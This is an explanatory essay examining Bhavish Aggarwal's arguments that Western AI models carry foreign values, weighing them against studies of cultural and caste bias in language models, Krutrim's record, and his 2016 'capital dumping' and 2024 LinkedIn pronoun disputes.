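# Bhavish Aggarwal on AI, Western Bias and Indian Values

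## Who is Bhavish Aggarwal, and why does he speak about AI in national terms?

Bhavish Aggarwal, born in Ludhiana in 1985, is an Indian entrepreneur who co-founded the ride-hailing company Ola and later founded the scooter maker Ola Electric and the AI company Krutrim. Since late 2023 he has argued in speeches, interviews and posts that AI models from Western companies carry foreign values, that India needs AI rooted in its own languages and culture, and that the country should own the computers that run its AI. He made a related case against American technology companies in 2016, long before he had an AI business.

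Aggarwal studied at the Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) Bombay, then joined Microsoft Research India, according to an August 2024 Gulf News profile. He left within two years. Outlook Business reported that his first venture, a travel site called Olatrip.com, failed to sell a single trip. He and an IIT batchmate, Ankit Bhati, then switched to taxis with an app that, like Uber's, connected riders with drivers. Early backers included Japan's SoftBank and the American fund Tiger Global. Ola Electric followed. It was incorporated on 3 February 2017 and expected its shares to begin trading on 9 August 2024, according to its listing prospectus (Ola Electric, 2024). Aggarwal pitched its electric vehicles against a Western rival too, telling Bloomberg in 2023, "Tesla is for the West, Ola is for the rest."

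He founded Krutrim, whose name means "artificial" in Sanskrit, in April 2023 and unveiled it on 15 December at an event on Ola's campus. Bangkok Post reported that the company was developing data centres and planned to eventually make its own servers and supercomputers. Its language model could understand more than 20 Indian languages and write in ten, according to Inc42's *Bhavish Aggarwal's AI Unicorn Krutrim Launches Its Chatbot*. In January 2024 Krutrim disclosed that it had raised $50 million at a valuation of $1 billion, which made it India's first new "unicorn" (a private start-up worth at least $1 billion) of the year, according to tissglibrary (2024), a library's digest of press reports. Investors had agreed to that valuation before the public could try the chatbot, which was released in a test version in February.

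Outlook Business' *Ola's Krutrim in Crisis* presents Krutrim as Aggarwal's reply to Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. In its account, Altman said on a visit to India that the country should not aspire to make foundation models, the large general-purpose models that other AI products rely on. Aggarwal summarized this as a Hindi taunt, roughly "you won't be able to do it", and promised that Indians would one day go to the San Francisco Bay Area and say the same. Altman visited in June 2023, two months after Aggarwal had founded Krutrim, so the remark may explain the tone of the launch better than the decision to start the company.

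### What a language model learns from

A large language model is a program that has learned from very large amounts of text to predict and produce language. ChatGPT runs on one, and so does Krutrim's chatbot. During training, the program repeatedly predicts the next word or piece of a word (a "token") in a text, compares its prediction with the actual text, and adjusts its internal numbers to make similar predictions slightly better. Over trillions of tokens, it picks up grammar, facts, and some of the writers' assumptions. The text is called training data; other kinds of model may use images or speech instead. Krutrim said it trained its first model on two trillion tokens but did not disclose the specifics, Analytics India Magazine reported.

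At this point, a model can continue a passage but makes a poor assistant. Developers therefore put it through post-training, in which they show it examples of good answers and reward the kinds of answer they prefer. They use this stage to shape its tone, what it refuses to do and how it handles disputed subjects such as religion or a contested border. So a model can come to lean toward one country's outlook because of the mix of text it learned from, without anyone intending it, or because of the answers developers chose to reward. More Indian text would address the first cause but might do little about the second.

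### The "capital dumping" dispute of 2016

In 2016 Aggarwal's company, Ola, was fighting a price war with Uber. That August, Uber sold its Chinese business to its local rival Didi Chuxing after investing $2 billion there, then moved much of its China budget to India, according to Quartz's *India’s startup billionaires are desperate to make the country like protectionist China*. The online retailer Flipkart faced similar competition from Amazon, which had committed $5 billion to India when Flipkart had raised about $3.2 billion in total. In early November Ola's chief operating officer, Pranay Jivrajka, asked for regulation against "predatory pricing and capital dumping". The Hans India's *Ola asks govt to stop ‘capital dumping’ by rivals* (2016) noted that Ola itself was heavily funded by foreign investors such as SoftBank.

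In trade law, dumping means selling goods abroad for less than their normal price at home. "Capital dumping" extends the term to a company that uses funds from elsewhere to sell below cost in a new market until its rivals give up, then raises its prices.

The complaint became a public controversy on 7 December 2016, at a conference in Bengaluru that the think tank Carnegie India ran with support from India's foreign ministry. Carnegie India's *2016 Global Technology Summit* (2016) describes the conference as the first in a series. Aggarwal shared a panel there with Sachin Bansal, Flipkart's co-founder. Bansal said China had told the world, "we need your capital, but we don't need your companies", and he wanted India to say the same. Aggarwal agreed about China. He said it had rightly seen that the consumer internet was important and had moved to protect it, using foreign capital and expertise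 to build domestic companies without letting the foreign companies in.

His argument was economic as well as patriotic. Businesses that connect buyers and sellers online tend toward monopoly, since every extra user makes the service more useful to the rest, so a company that can afford to lose money for longer can buy the users and keep the market. India had little venture capital of its own, so Indian founders had to raise money abroad, where they competed with companies that could point to profits in other countries. He called this "a very unfair playing field", as quoted in Peermohamed's *Ola, Flipkart seek market protection against global rivals Amazon, Uber*. If he was right, the company with the most money would win, even if a rival had the better product. "The real fight is on capital, not innovation," he said, in the version printed in Business Insider India's *Sachin Bansal, Bhavish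 Aggarwal say India needs more capital, not foreign companies* (2016). Bansal added that the better jobs created by an Uber ride were in the United States. Sharad Sharma of iSpirt, a software think tank, gave the two some support, saying that actual practice in India favoured multinationals.

Much of the reaction was hostile. Business Standard's *New-age Bombay Club*, an editorial whose title refers to a group of industrialists who had used similar language 23 years earlier, argued that the allegation was unfounded. Uber and Amazon were losing money in India, but so were Ola and Flipkart, which also relied on deep discounts and foreign investors. The editorial added that when Mumbai taxi drivers went on strike against Ola and Uber, the online companies had wanted the government to stay out of it. The venture capitalist Mahesh Murthy put his criticism more rudely in FactorDaily's *Amazon vs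 Flipkart and Uber vs Ola. It’s not about capital dumping* (2017). He wrote that one of Ola's investors was now asking for a level playing field but had seen no need for one while Ola was crushing older taxi companies.

Part of this does not apply to Aggarwal. He had never objected to foreign money as such, and he told the panel that a company is Indian if its entrepreneurs and managers are in India. Ola qualified by that test, although foreign funds owned most of it and he and Bhati kept only around 10%. Asking for foreign capital without foreign competitors is at least consistent, though the test may be too convenient.

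The discounts are harder to explain away. In The News Minute's interview *Fighting Uber to avoid monopoly, not asking for govt protection*, Jivrajka said that what mattered was the source of the money and the intent behind it, because Uber was using profits from other countries to cover losses in India and so monopolise the market. But Peermohamed's report traced some of Uber's Indian budget to $3.5 billion raised from Saudi Arabia's public fund, and that is investors' money, much like SoftBank's. Jivrajka also said that Ola was not against foreign companies and that India, as a democracy, could not act like China, which is hard to reconcile with what Aggarwal had praised on stage. He made a stronger point about the rules on dumping, which he said had developed around manufacturing and were unclear about services.

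Padmanabhan (2017), a fellow at Carnegie India, argued in *Hand in the Cookie Jar* that the complaint was really a dispute between smaller and bigger companies, wherever their founders came from. Customers gain from a subsidy war while it lasts, and they keep gaining as long as they can easily switch to a newcomer. He worried that the survivors might lobby for rules that let them recover their losses or keep new rivals out.

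A case against Ola also provides some hard evidence. In 2015 two older taxi companies, Fast Track and Meru, complained that Ola was using investors' money to price them out of Bengaluru. The case was still open when Aggarwal made much the same accusation against Uber. The regulator decided it in July 2017, and Competition Commission of India's *Fast Track Call Cab Pvt. Ltd. Vs ANI Technologies Pvt. Ltd* (2017) sets out Ola's and Uber's monthly margins in the city from September 2013 to September 2015. Ola's were positive until May 2014 and negative from June. Uber's were negative from October 2013, and its losses were deeper than Ola's in every month except December 2014 and January 2015. The Commission concluded that Ola had not started the aggressive pricing and seemed to be reacting to Uber. Over the first nine months of 2015, Uber's share of trips rose from 6–7% to 36–37%, while Ola's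 fell from 75–76% to 58–59%.

So Aggarwal was right that Uber sold below cost, and in this one city it did so earlier and on a larger scale than Ola. The order gives less support to his central point, that access to capital was unequal. The Commission largely accepted that Ola's low prices came from private equity funding rather than efficiency, and it saw no evidence that access to such funding was inequitable. The figures can be read either way. Ola had raised about ₹5,505 crore (one crore is ten million) by September 2015, compared with ₹162 crore for Uber's Indian company six months earlier, but Uber's American parent had 15 to 20 times Ola's resources. Aggarwal argued that the parent's money is what counts, which seems reasonable for a company that can move its budget from one country to another.

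The order is limited evidence because the case was not against Uber and the data stop more than a year before the panel. The Commission closed the case because it did not find Ola dominant, so its comments on pricing were incidental to the decision. Bakshi (2022) reported in *Ola Has Not Abused Its Dominant Position, Not Used Predatory Pricing* that an appeal tribunal refused to set the order aside.

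Aggarwal himself had stopped pressing the charge by then. Early in 2017 he told the Economic Times that government agencies should decide whether capital dumping was happening and whether to prevent it, and that he was concentrating on his business. Inc42's *Ola CEO Bhavish Aggarwal Takes U-Turn On Capital Dumping By Foreign Players* quotes him, though "U-turn" is a little strong, since he didn't withdraw the charge. Business Standard reported that in April he was back to saying Americans were "carpet bombing" India with capital while Ola fought a guerrilla war.

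Much of what he later said about AI already appeared in the panel: the American giant with too much money, the Indian company building skills at home, and China as the country that got it right. The panel's complaints were about money, jobs and access to the government, and nobody seems to have suggested that Uber's app carried American values. That cultural argument came with language models, which, unlike a taxi app, answer questions about history, religion and politics.

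### What he has to sell

Aggarwal sells the Indian alternative that he calls for. In May 2024, after a quarrel with LinkedIn, he moved Ola from Microsoft's cloud to Krutrim's and invited other Indian companies to follow. Renting out computing has since become Krutrim's main business. Krutrim (2026) described itself as a domestic provider of AI cloud services and reported its first annual net profit, on revenue of about ₹300 crore. Indian companies that come to see foreign computing as a danger are more likely to become its customers. This is a good reason to check his claims against evidence from people who do not stand to gain, though his commercial interest does not make them false.

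His main statements on AI, by date:

- **December 2023:** At Krutrim's launch he says that AI models learn largely from English, and that language carries cultural values.
- **February 2024:** Releasing the chatbot to the public, he says Krutrim has "rooted" it in Indian values and data.
- **May 2024:** He accuses LinkedIn of imposing a political ideology after its AI refers to him as "they".
- **July 2024:** He describes the export of Indian data, and its return as AI for sale, as "techno-colonialism".
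- **2025:** He promotes new Krutrim models and the assistant Kruti as AI made for Indian languages and Indian users.

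## What does he say is wrong with Western AI models, and does the evidence support him?

Aggarwal made the cultural argument at Krutrim's launch in December 2023. He said that AI models learn mostly from English and that language is "the vehicle for cultural values, context and ethos", so these models cannot capture a country with as many languages and cultures as India. Northeast Herald's *Ola's Bhavish Aggarwal unveils India-first AI model Krutrim* (2023) quotes the speech at some length.

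He also argued, in Inc42's *Can Bhavish Aggarwal’s Krutrim Take On ChatGPT*, that if developers cared about democratic values, about 20% of the data in their models would be Indian. Because the share is lower, he said, the models produce "a caricature of India", even in something as basic as a woman's saree. His figure is close to India's share of the world's population, about 18%. *Krutrim LLM* (Kallappa, Kamble and colleagues, 2025), the technical paper on Krutrim's first model, puts Indian languages at just 1% of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers train on. The 1% figure understates India's presence, since many Indians write online in English, but it does show that Indian languages are underrepresented.

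When Krutrim opened its chatbot to the public in February 2024, Aggarwal wrote that the company had rooted it "strongly into Indian values and data". He admitted that it would sometimes hallucinate, or state falsehoods as fact, but promised that it would do so less than global chatbots on Indian subjects, according to Analytics India Magazine's *Ola’s Krutrim Rolls Out Public Beta Access*.

Aggarwal made his fullest criticism in July 2024, in an interview with the news agency ANI that appears in India Tribune's *One day, we'll say ‘tumse nah ho payega’*. He said that if you ask ChatGPT about India, "it'll answer something from the New York Times", because most Indian data is not online. If India did not have its own AI, he said, AI would "culturally subsume us". As a small example of the remedy, he said Krutrim had hired people with doctorates in Sanskrit to point its training toward primary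 sources such as the Ramayana, the Mahabharata and the Vedas, and was starting to do the same for other languages. He wanted neither the New York Times's view of these texts nor "some Indian opinion about our sources".

Aggarwal claims that Western models know too little about India, that they lean toward Western values, and that a model built in India would do better. Each claim could be true or false independently of the others. For example, a model could know Indian wedding customs in detail and still answer moral questions according to Western values.

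### How values get into a chatbot

Training text and post-training can each bias a model's answers. If most of the text portrays married men who live with their parents as immature, or if developers reward answers that stress personal choice, the chatbot may advise such a man to move out. Instructions can also change the answers without changing the model. The company running the chatbot can place them ahead of every conversation, and users can add their own, such as "I live in Lucknow".

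Aggarwal's launch speech was almost entirely about training data, but the instructions given to a model also matter a good deal. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues, 2026) showed this using 101 questions from the World Values Survey, a long-running international survey of beliefs. The study put the questions to GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash and the Chinese model Qwen3, in seven languages and for 13 countries, including India in Hindi. It then measured how far each answer was from those of real respondents, on a scale from 0 to 1.

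Translating the question hardly helped, and on average it moved three of the four models' answers slightly further from those of people who speak the language. Asking a model to predict how someone from the country would answer worked best for three of the models, and cut GPT-5.4's average distance from people's answers from 0.343 to 0.270. India was among the countries where prediction helped most. So language does not carry values as directly as Aggarwal suggested, and the models seem to contain information about Indian opinion that doesn't shape their answers unless they are asked to predict it.

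### Do the models know too little about India?

Western models do have large gaps in their knowledge of everyday Indian customs. In *Common to Whom?* (2026), Madhusudan, More and colleagues asked five people in each of five Indian regions about everyday matters such as gifts, food and festivals. They kept an answer for a region if at least four of its five people agreed. This produced 1,630 questions, such as "In South India, what is the most common gift given to new parents?", which they put to eight models 30 times each. The models were fully right between 13.4% and 20.9% of the time, with GPT-5.2 at 18.6%.

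Those scores look worse than they are, because an answer that added or left out a significant detail counted as only partly right. With half marks for such answers, every model scored about 50%. Between 11% and 18% of answers were outright wrong, so the models' answers about Indian life seem to be more often vague than wrong. Five people recruited online are also weak evidence of what people in South India do.

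In *SANSKRITI* (2025), a test of knowledge of Indian culture, language models did well on religion and medicine but generally struggled with costumes, cuisines and art. They also did poorly on north-eastern states such as Sikkim and Tripura, but better on Delhi and Maharashtra. The weak results on costumes lend some support to Aggarwal's complaint about sarees, although he was talking about outputs in general and the test used written questions.

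OpenAI has conceded part of Aggarwal's point, though it has no interest in exaggerating the problem. For *Introducing IndQA* (2025), 261 Indian experts wrote 2,278 test questions in 12 languages, and OpenAI said its models still had substantial room to improve. The company kept only questions that most of its strongest models had failed, so a low score does not show how often the models get ordinary questions wrong.

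Some of what the models lack was never on the internet in any language. Shaastra's *AI for India* (2026) describes a dish that the Ho people of Jharkhand make from the flowers of the amaltas tree, which they call hari ba. When asked for the recipe, an AI model suggested that the user might mean "hari bhari subzi" and replied with instructions for a vegetable stir-fry. Karya, an Indian company that collects language data, got the real recipe by working with a Ho woman who photographed each step. This supports Aggarwal's call for more Indian data, but scholars could not have found this recipe in ancient texts.

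### Do they lean toward Western values?

*Fluent but Foreign* (Agarwal, Sitaram and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct test. It compared six general models with six built for India, including Krutrim-2, a later and larger Krutrim model. It used 94 questions that Indians and Americans answered differently in the Pew Research Center's international surveys. One asked whether military rule would be a good way to govern the country. The table gives the answers from Indians, Americans, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and Sarvam-M, a model from the Indian company Sarvam.

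| Military rule would be | Indians | Americans | Llama 3.1 8B | Sarvam-M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very bad | 17% | 63% | 99% | 98% |
| Somewhat bad | 11% | 19% | under 1% | 1% |
| Somewhat good | 23% | 13% | under 1% | under 1% |
| Very good | 30% | 4% | under 1% | under 1% |
| Refused to answer | 19% | under 1% | under 1% | under 1% |

The percentages for the models are probabilities. The researchers did not ask for one written reply but read off how likely the model was to choose each option, and averaged this over different orderings of the options in case the model favoured, say, whichever came first. They then calculated how similar the model's spread of answers was to each country's:

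Similarity = 1 − Jensen–Shannon distance

The distance is 0 when two spreads are identical and, using base-2 logarithms, 1 when they don't overlap at all. Based on the rounded percentages above, Sarvam-M's similarity is about 0.23 with India and 0.59 with the United States. Subtracting the American figure from the Indian one gives −0.36. Because the two publics differ more on some questions than on others, the researchers divided this result by the distance between the two publics, which is about 0.52 here. Sarvam-M therefore scores roughly −0.7 on this question, on a scale from −1 (fully American) to +1 (fully Indian).

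Sarvam-M averaged −0.22 over all 94 questions, a tilt toward American opinion. Krutrim-2 also tilted toward American opinion by a statistically significant margin. No model tilted significantly toward Indian opinion when the researchers asked the questions in plain English. In a separate test with ten World Values Survey questions, the average American was closer to the average Indian than any of the six Indian models was.

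So Aggarwal is right about which way AI models lean, at least for these models. Most were small, and the researchers could not run the opinion test on GPT-4o, the one leading model in the study, because the test needs a model's raw probabilities.

However, "Western" only roughly describes what they found. Americans were divided about military rule while the models were nearly unanimous, so Sarvam-M matched neither country well. Post-training may explain some of this, since developers often reward firm answers in favour of democracy. It is also unclear whether an Indian developer should want to correct the mismatch. More than half of the Indian respondents thought military rule would be somewhat or very good, and a model that reflected their views faithfully would often recommend it. Aggarwal appealed to democratic values when he asked for data in proportion to population, but on this question,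 matching the population would make a model more supportive of military rule.

### Would an Indian-built model do better?

Indian developers made several of the Indian models by further training foreign ones, so the models can be compared before and after that training. Sarvam-M started from a model by the French company Mistral. On 29 questions about Indian etiquette, Agarwal and colleagues found that the original got 61% right and Sarvam-M only 35%. In one question, a guest at a friend's house in India passes the salt with her left hand. Mistral's model correctly classified this as unacceptable and Sarvam-M did not. On factual questions about Indian culture, three of the four Indian models that the researchers could compare this way did worse than their starting points, and the fourth gained less than three percentage points.

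The same researchers had 115 Indians write short essays, most of them with suggestions from either GPT-4o or Sarvam-M. When the subject was a favourite food or public figure, 92% of Sarvam-M's first suggestions were non-Indian, such as pizza or Oprah Winfrey. When one participant chose Indian Independence Day as a favourite festival, the model suggested a barbecue. When told that the user was Indian, it always suggested Indian subjects, but it still produced tourist-brochure phrases like "spices that tell a story".

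The researchers blame the training data. Developers of Indian models often machine-translate English examples into Hindi, so the Hindi text keeps Western assumptions. Adding a little Indian material late in training also doesn't outweigh the much larger amount of Western text that came before.

*Inspect India Evals* (2026) provides some evidence on the other side. Sarvam-M scored 60% on its test of Indian law, history, health policy, agriculture and state government, while four general models scored between 10% and 30%. This may show that Indian training helps with public affairs even if it does little for etiquette or opinion, but I would not give this result much weight.

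All five scores are exact multiples of ten. That would be an odd coincidence if all 300 of the test's questions were scored, so the scoring may have covered far fewer.

### Krutrim as a test case

Krutrim is a better test of Aggarwal's claim than most, because the company trained its first model from scratch. Kallappa and colleagues describe a small model with 7 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). They say that "hundreds of billions" of its two trillion tokens (pieces of text) were in Indian languages, which means between a tenth and a half. That range includes Aggarwal's 20%, but it is too wide to show whether Krutrim met it. The team also built a new tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, because existing ones split Indian words into too many pieces, making the model slower and less accurate.

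Krutrim did well on the language benchmarks. On a test of whether a passage is positive or negative, it scored between 94% and 97% in eight Indian languages, while GPT-3.5, the model behind the free ChatGPT of the time, scored between 50% and 96%. In English, Krutrim averaged 0.57, against 0.55 for Meta's Llama 2. Some of the comparisons may be unreliable. In each of seven languages, GPT-3.5 has the same score for translation as for recognizing paraphrases, which looks like a copying error because the two tests use different measures.

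None of these benchmarks tests values. To shape the model's values, the team relied on post-training, which began with about 20,000 examples on safety topics. They write that Krutrim "does not favour one religion or caste", but the sample of output they use to illustrate this is weak evidence for it.

The public chatbot did badly on facts, including facts about India. NDTV reported that when a user asked a leading question about China winning the World Cup, the chatbot replied that China had won the 1983 Cricket World Cup by beating Australia. India won that tournament. Reporters at Analytics India Magazine tried the chatbot and found that it seemed to hallucinate more than its rivals, even in English, contrary to Aggarwal's promise. The company acknowledged that its training data was limited and could lead to "occasional inaccuracies or biases".

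Krutrim's own tests also found problems with accuracy. Before extra training, the model gave false facts in about 33% of its answers to factual questions. The launch version answered 68.67% of a set of users' questions accurately, compared with 80.87% and 77.43% for two leading AI search services. A later version reached 79.13%, so the company fixed much of the problem. In *Say hello to Kruti*, Krutrim conceded that its first chatbot had been prone to "industry errors like hallucinations".

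The chatbot also told some users that OpenAI had created it. Krutrim blamed a leak from an open-source dataset used in fine-tuning, Analytics India Magazine reported. That is plausible, as such datasets often include answers written by ChatGPT. If so, the chatbot was fine-tuned partly on an American chatbot's answers and probably picked up other habits from them too. The problem returned about a year later, according to Telecomlive's *Ola’s Krutrim faces fresh scrutiny*.

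The chatbot also refused to discuss OpenAI or its models with reporters, and it gave a standard reply when The Telegraph Online asked about Prime Minister Narendra Modi. Google's Gemini had just caused a row in India with its answers about Modi, so this may have been ordinary corporate caution and seems unlikely to reflect Indian values.

### Whose values are "Indian values"?

Aggarwal's named sources are all Hindu scriptures and epics. He presents them as India's common inheritance, and told ANI that the country's ancient philosophies are "the genuine liberal". But about 14% of Indians are Muslim, and India also has Christians, Sikhs, Buddhists and followers of tribal religions. Even among Hindus, what people believe today may differ from what the texts teach. Setting aside "Indian opinion about our sources" would also exclude centuries of argument over them, including objections from people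 at the bottom of the caste system, the hereditary ranking that still shapes much of Indian life.

Models already favour socially dominant groups. In *How Deep Is Representational Bias in LLMs?* (2025), Seth, Choudhary and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo write 7,200 stories about births, weddings and deaths in four Indian states, then compared the characters with census figures. When the prompt simply asked for a birth story, the share of characters from "General" castes, those outside the government's lists of disadvantaged groups, exceeded their share of the population by 34 percentage points in Odisha and 54 in Uttar Pradesh. Hindus were overrepresented in all four states. Asking for "a different" story sometimes corrected the caste balance and sometimes overcorrected it, but did little to correct the religious balance in three of the states.

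This bias favours dominant groups within India, so "Western" is the wrong word for it. The researchers suspect that the model turns a modest majority in its data into near-total dominance by picking the most likely story each time. They could not inspect the training data, but if they are right, raising the Indian share to 20% would not be enough and could even reinforce the hierarchy. In *AmchiBias* (2026), all five models tested, including some built for Indian languages, preferred caste stereotypes in English more often than chance, which the paper links to Indian web text. *AMBEDKAR* (2025) reports caste bias in the Indian-built OpenHathi, among other models.

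Culture also varies by region within India. Madhusudan and colleagues found 132 questions on which all five regions had a settled answer, and the regions all agreed on only 52 of them. When models chose between unlabelled regional answers, they picked those of North and Central India 30–40% more often than expected. An Indian developer who aimed at one national culture could easily favour some regions over others too.

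Someone has to choose the values, and Sanskrit scholars are only one option. Developers could also ask the public. The survey in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) had a representative sample of 3,000 Indian adults judge answers that differed on matters such as gender roles and tradition. This would show what Indians prefer, but a majority can be unfair to a minority. *AMBEDKAR* instead uses the Constitution, which guarantees equality, as its standard. That standard would rule out both caste discrimination and military rule, even if a survey or an old text supported them.

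Aggarwal's call for safety work "grounded in an Indian perspective" is strongest on caste. For *How AI Models Reproduce Caste Bias* (2026), the Center for the Study of Organized Hate asked Grok, Gemini and Claude to name a person doing manual scavenging, the removal of human waste by hand, which Indian law bans. All three supplied a name without warning, and Grok chose Ramesh Valmiki, whose surname is associated with communities forced into that work. The audit used a small set of prompts, but *IndiCASA* (2025) offers a possible explanation. Most models it covers show less bias on religion than on other subjects, perhaps because developers everywhere treat religion as sensitive, while few people outside South Asia think to check for caste.

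## What was the dispute with LinkedIn about pronouns, and whose values were at stake?

In early May 2024 Aggarwal asked an AI tool on LinkedIn, Microsoft's professional networking site, who he was. According to NDTV, the tool described him as the head of Olacabs.com, "a position they have held since September 2010", and referred to "their" skills. He posted a screenshot on LinkedIn and wrote that he hoped this "pronoun illness" would not reach India. He added that many big-city schools were already teaching it and that he saw pronouns on many CVs. Gupta, in *Ola To Shift Entire Workload To Sister Firm Krutrim*, dates the post to 6 May.

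LinkedIn removed the post, with a notice that it broke the site's "Professional Community Policies". Aggarwal responded on X that LinkedIn's AI was "imposing a political ideology on Indian users", and that this was why India had to build its own technology. When he posted on LinkedIn to complain about the removal, the company deleted that post too.

On 11 May he published a much longer statement on X, most of which appears in Storyboard18's *Ola's Bhavish Aggarwal reveals reason behind "pronoun illness" post* (2024). He called the use of pronouns "a woke political ideology of entitlement" ("woke" is a mostly hostile word for progressive views on race and gender). He also promised that Ola would leave Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, within a week, and that he would work with Indian developers on a social network that no company controlled.

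Aggarwal treated the pronoun and the removal as a single act of imposition. The removal supports his case much better than the pronoun does.

### Why a chatbot might write "they"

English speakers use "they" for one person in two ways. Some non-binary people, who do not identify as simply a man or a woman, choose it as their pronoun. Much more often, people use it when they don't know someone's gender, as in "somebody left their umbrella". Aggarwal wrote that India had "no need for new pronouns", but the second use is centuries old. *Bhavish Aggarwal’s issue with pronouns*, an opinion piece in The News Minute, cites the Oxford English Dictionary's example from 1375 and adds that grammarians began to object only in the eighteenth century.

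LinkedIn's tool was probably using "they" in this older way. Its answer reads like a summary of a profile page, with a job title, a start date, a degree and a list of skills. LinkedIn lets members add their pronouns but does not require it. If a member has not added them, a tool working only from the profile must guess from the name or avoid gendered pronouns, and a wrong guess can offend. Google faced the same choice in 2018 and stopped Gmail's sentence suggestions from using "him" or "her" after the software had called an investor "him". Data Center Dynamics asked LinkedIn whether its model was simply gender-neutral for convenience, and reported no reply.

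Other chatbots handled famous people differently. *Ola CEO's 'Pronoun Illness' Remark* (Rizwan, 2024) compares answers from ChatGPT, Google's Gemini, Snapchat's My AI and Krutrim about well-known Indians, such as the javelin thrower Neeraj Chopra, and about invented people. All four used "he" or "she" for the celebrities. For invented people with gender-neutral names, Gemini guessed a gender, My AI was inconsistent, ChatGPT used "they", and Krutrim either used "they" or avoided pronouns. For invented people with conventionally male or female names, ChatGPT and Krutrim used "he" or "she".

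Aggarwal had some reason to find his case odd, since his gender is well known. But his own chatbot also sometimes wrote "they" when a name gave no clue to gender. This may have come from ChatGPT, whose answers seem to have been in the chatbot's fine-tuning data. If so, a foreign habit did enter an Indian product. Nobody at Krutrim seems to have regarded it as an ideology, though.

Any default pronoun reflects some values. Writing "he" for everyone treats men as the norm, and guessing from names assumes that a name shows which pronoun is right. Using "they" puts avoiding a mistake ahead of sounding natural, a priority that probably owes something to American companies' concern about misgendering, or referring to people as a gender they are not. Still, this was far from an imposition, because the tool did not prompt Aggarwal to use anyone's pronouns or to state his own.

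### Who decides what comes down

With the removal, LinkedIn exercised power over what an Indian could say to other Indians. Its rules at the time banned "misgendering or deadnaming of transgender individuals" (deadnaming is using a name that someone has given up). But the screenshot was about Aggarwal himself, and LinkedIn has not said publicly which rule he broke. Calling other people's pronouns an illness could also have counted as an attack on their identity.

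Rizwan describes three ways LinkedIn catches posts. Software blocks some within 300 milliseconds, before anyone but the author can see them. It flags others for human reviewers, and members can report the rest. Aggarwal's first post had drawn plenty of public criticism before it disappeared, so a person probably decided to remove it. LinkedIn says it generally tells members why it has removed something and lets them appeal. Aggarwal said he got no notice the second time and that the whole thread had vanished.

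A later change at LinkedIn gave some support to his worry about foreign control. On 28 July 2025 the company deleted the line about misgendering from its policy. It told reporters that its underlying rules had not changed, according to Engadget's *LinkedIn quietly removed references to deadnaming and misgendering*, but The Advocate found that it had not announced the deletion. Neither Aggarwal nor the transgender Indians who had relied on that line had a say in the decision.

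He proposed to take such decisions away from companies by building social media as digital public infrastructure (DPI), shared digital systems that many companies can build on. He named three Indian examples. Aadhaar is the national identity number. UPI lets customers of different banks pay each other through whichever payment app each prefers. ONDC is meant to let a buyer on one shopping app order from a seller on another.

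Applied to social media, this would presumably mean keeping posts and follower lists in a shared system that people reach through competing apps. Users could then switch apps without losing their audience. Mastodon and Bluesky, two networks built on open standards, already work roughly like this. Aggarwal's post set out principles rather than a design. Under those principles, creators would own their data, and the only "community guidelines" would be Indian law. "No corporate person should be able to decide what will be banned," he wrote.

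That last principle is difficult to apply because the law allows a great deal that few people want to see, including spam, most insults and much bad medical advice. If the apps may filter it out, companies are again deciding what people see, but without filtering everyone gets all of it. Bluesky partly addresses this by letting users choose among filters that different groups run. That might satisfy Aggarwal, though he did not discuss it.

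His plan would also leave the government and the courts as the only censors. Indian law restricts speech more than American law does, including speech that deliberately outrages religious feelings. The government can also order platforms to block posts, usually in secret. In February 2024, three months before the LinkedIn dispute, X said it had withheld accounts and posts in India on government orders that it disagreed with. When LinkedIn deleted Aggarwal's post, he could complain to his nearly 480,000 followers on X. If a blocking order applied across a shared network, a user would have no rival app to turn to.

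Under his rule, the original post would probably have stayed up. A 2019 Indian law made verbal and emotional abuse of a transgender person a crime, but a general remark about pronouns would be hard to prosecute under it.

The social network does not seem to have got beyond the announcement. *Can Bhavish Aggarwal Drag Ola Krutrim Out Of The Rut?* (Sil, 2026) reviews Krutrim's launches and abandoned projects, including models, assistants, chips and cloud services, and a social network is not among them.

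### Was he right about Indian culture?

Aggarwal said that Indian culture "didn't need pronouns to be inclusive for thousands of years". He said he had learnt on a visit to Ayodhya, the city of the god Rama, that transgender people received special respect in ancient times.

Hijras are a long-established community. Most were regarded as boys at birth and live as women or as neither men nor women. Many live in households under a guru, and families have traditionally asked them to bless weddings and newborn children. In a story many hijras tell, Rama went into exile and told the men and women who had followed him to go home. The hijras, being neither, stayed, and he rewarded their loyalty with the power to give blessings.

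India's Supreme Court retold that story in its April 2014 judgment in *National Legal Services Authority v. Union of India*, which recognized a third gender in law and affirmed each person's right to identify as male, female or third gender. The United States did not issue a passport with a third gender marker until 2021. So Aggarwal was right that India did not need Western companies to introduce it to the idea. But this also makes it harder to describe recognizing people who are neither men nor women as a Western import.

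His claim that Indian culture "has always respected all" is much weaker. In 1871 the British colonial government passed a law that required police to keep registers of "eunuchs", as it called hijras, and allowed them to arrest hijras for wearing women's clothes in public. Foreigners can fairly be blamed for that law, but in the 2014 judgment the court also described exclusion from jobs, schools and medical care in independent India. It ordered governments to extend to transgender people the quotas that other disadvantaged groups receive. A family may want a hijra's blessing at a wedding and still refuse to rent to one. The tradition also offers little to transgender men. Ketty Avashia, a trans man and an executive at Wells Fargo in India, told Analytics India Magazine (2024) that he grew isolated in a culture that did not accept people like him.

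Farhana M, a recruiter at the software company Atlassian, pointed out that Indian languages have gender-neutral pronouns of their own. In Hindi, *vah* means both "he" and "she", although the verb often shows the person's gender. Hindi speakers also use the plural *ve* ("they") to refer respectfully to one person, and could use it for Aggarwal.

He could still consistently honour hijras and dislike seeing pronouns on an English CV. He said people added them because multinational companies expected it, which is probably true of some employees. His supporters took up this part of the argument. ThePrint's *Ola CEO ditches Microsoft’s Azure over ‘woke pronouns’* quoted one who thanked him for speaking out about "woke foreign influence" and another who saw an agenda carried out by American corporations. (Aggarwal is an investor in ThePrint, as the article disclosed.) The hashtag #BoycottLinkedIn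 trended on X.

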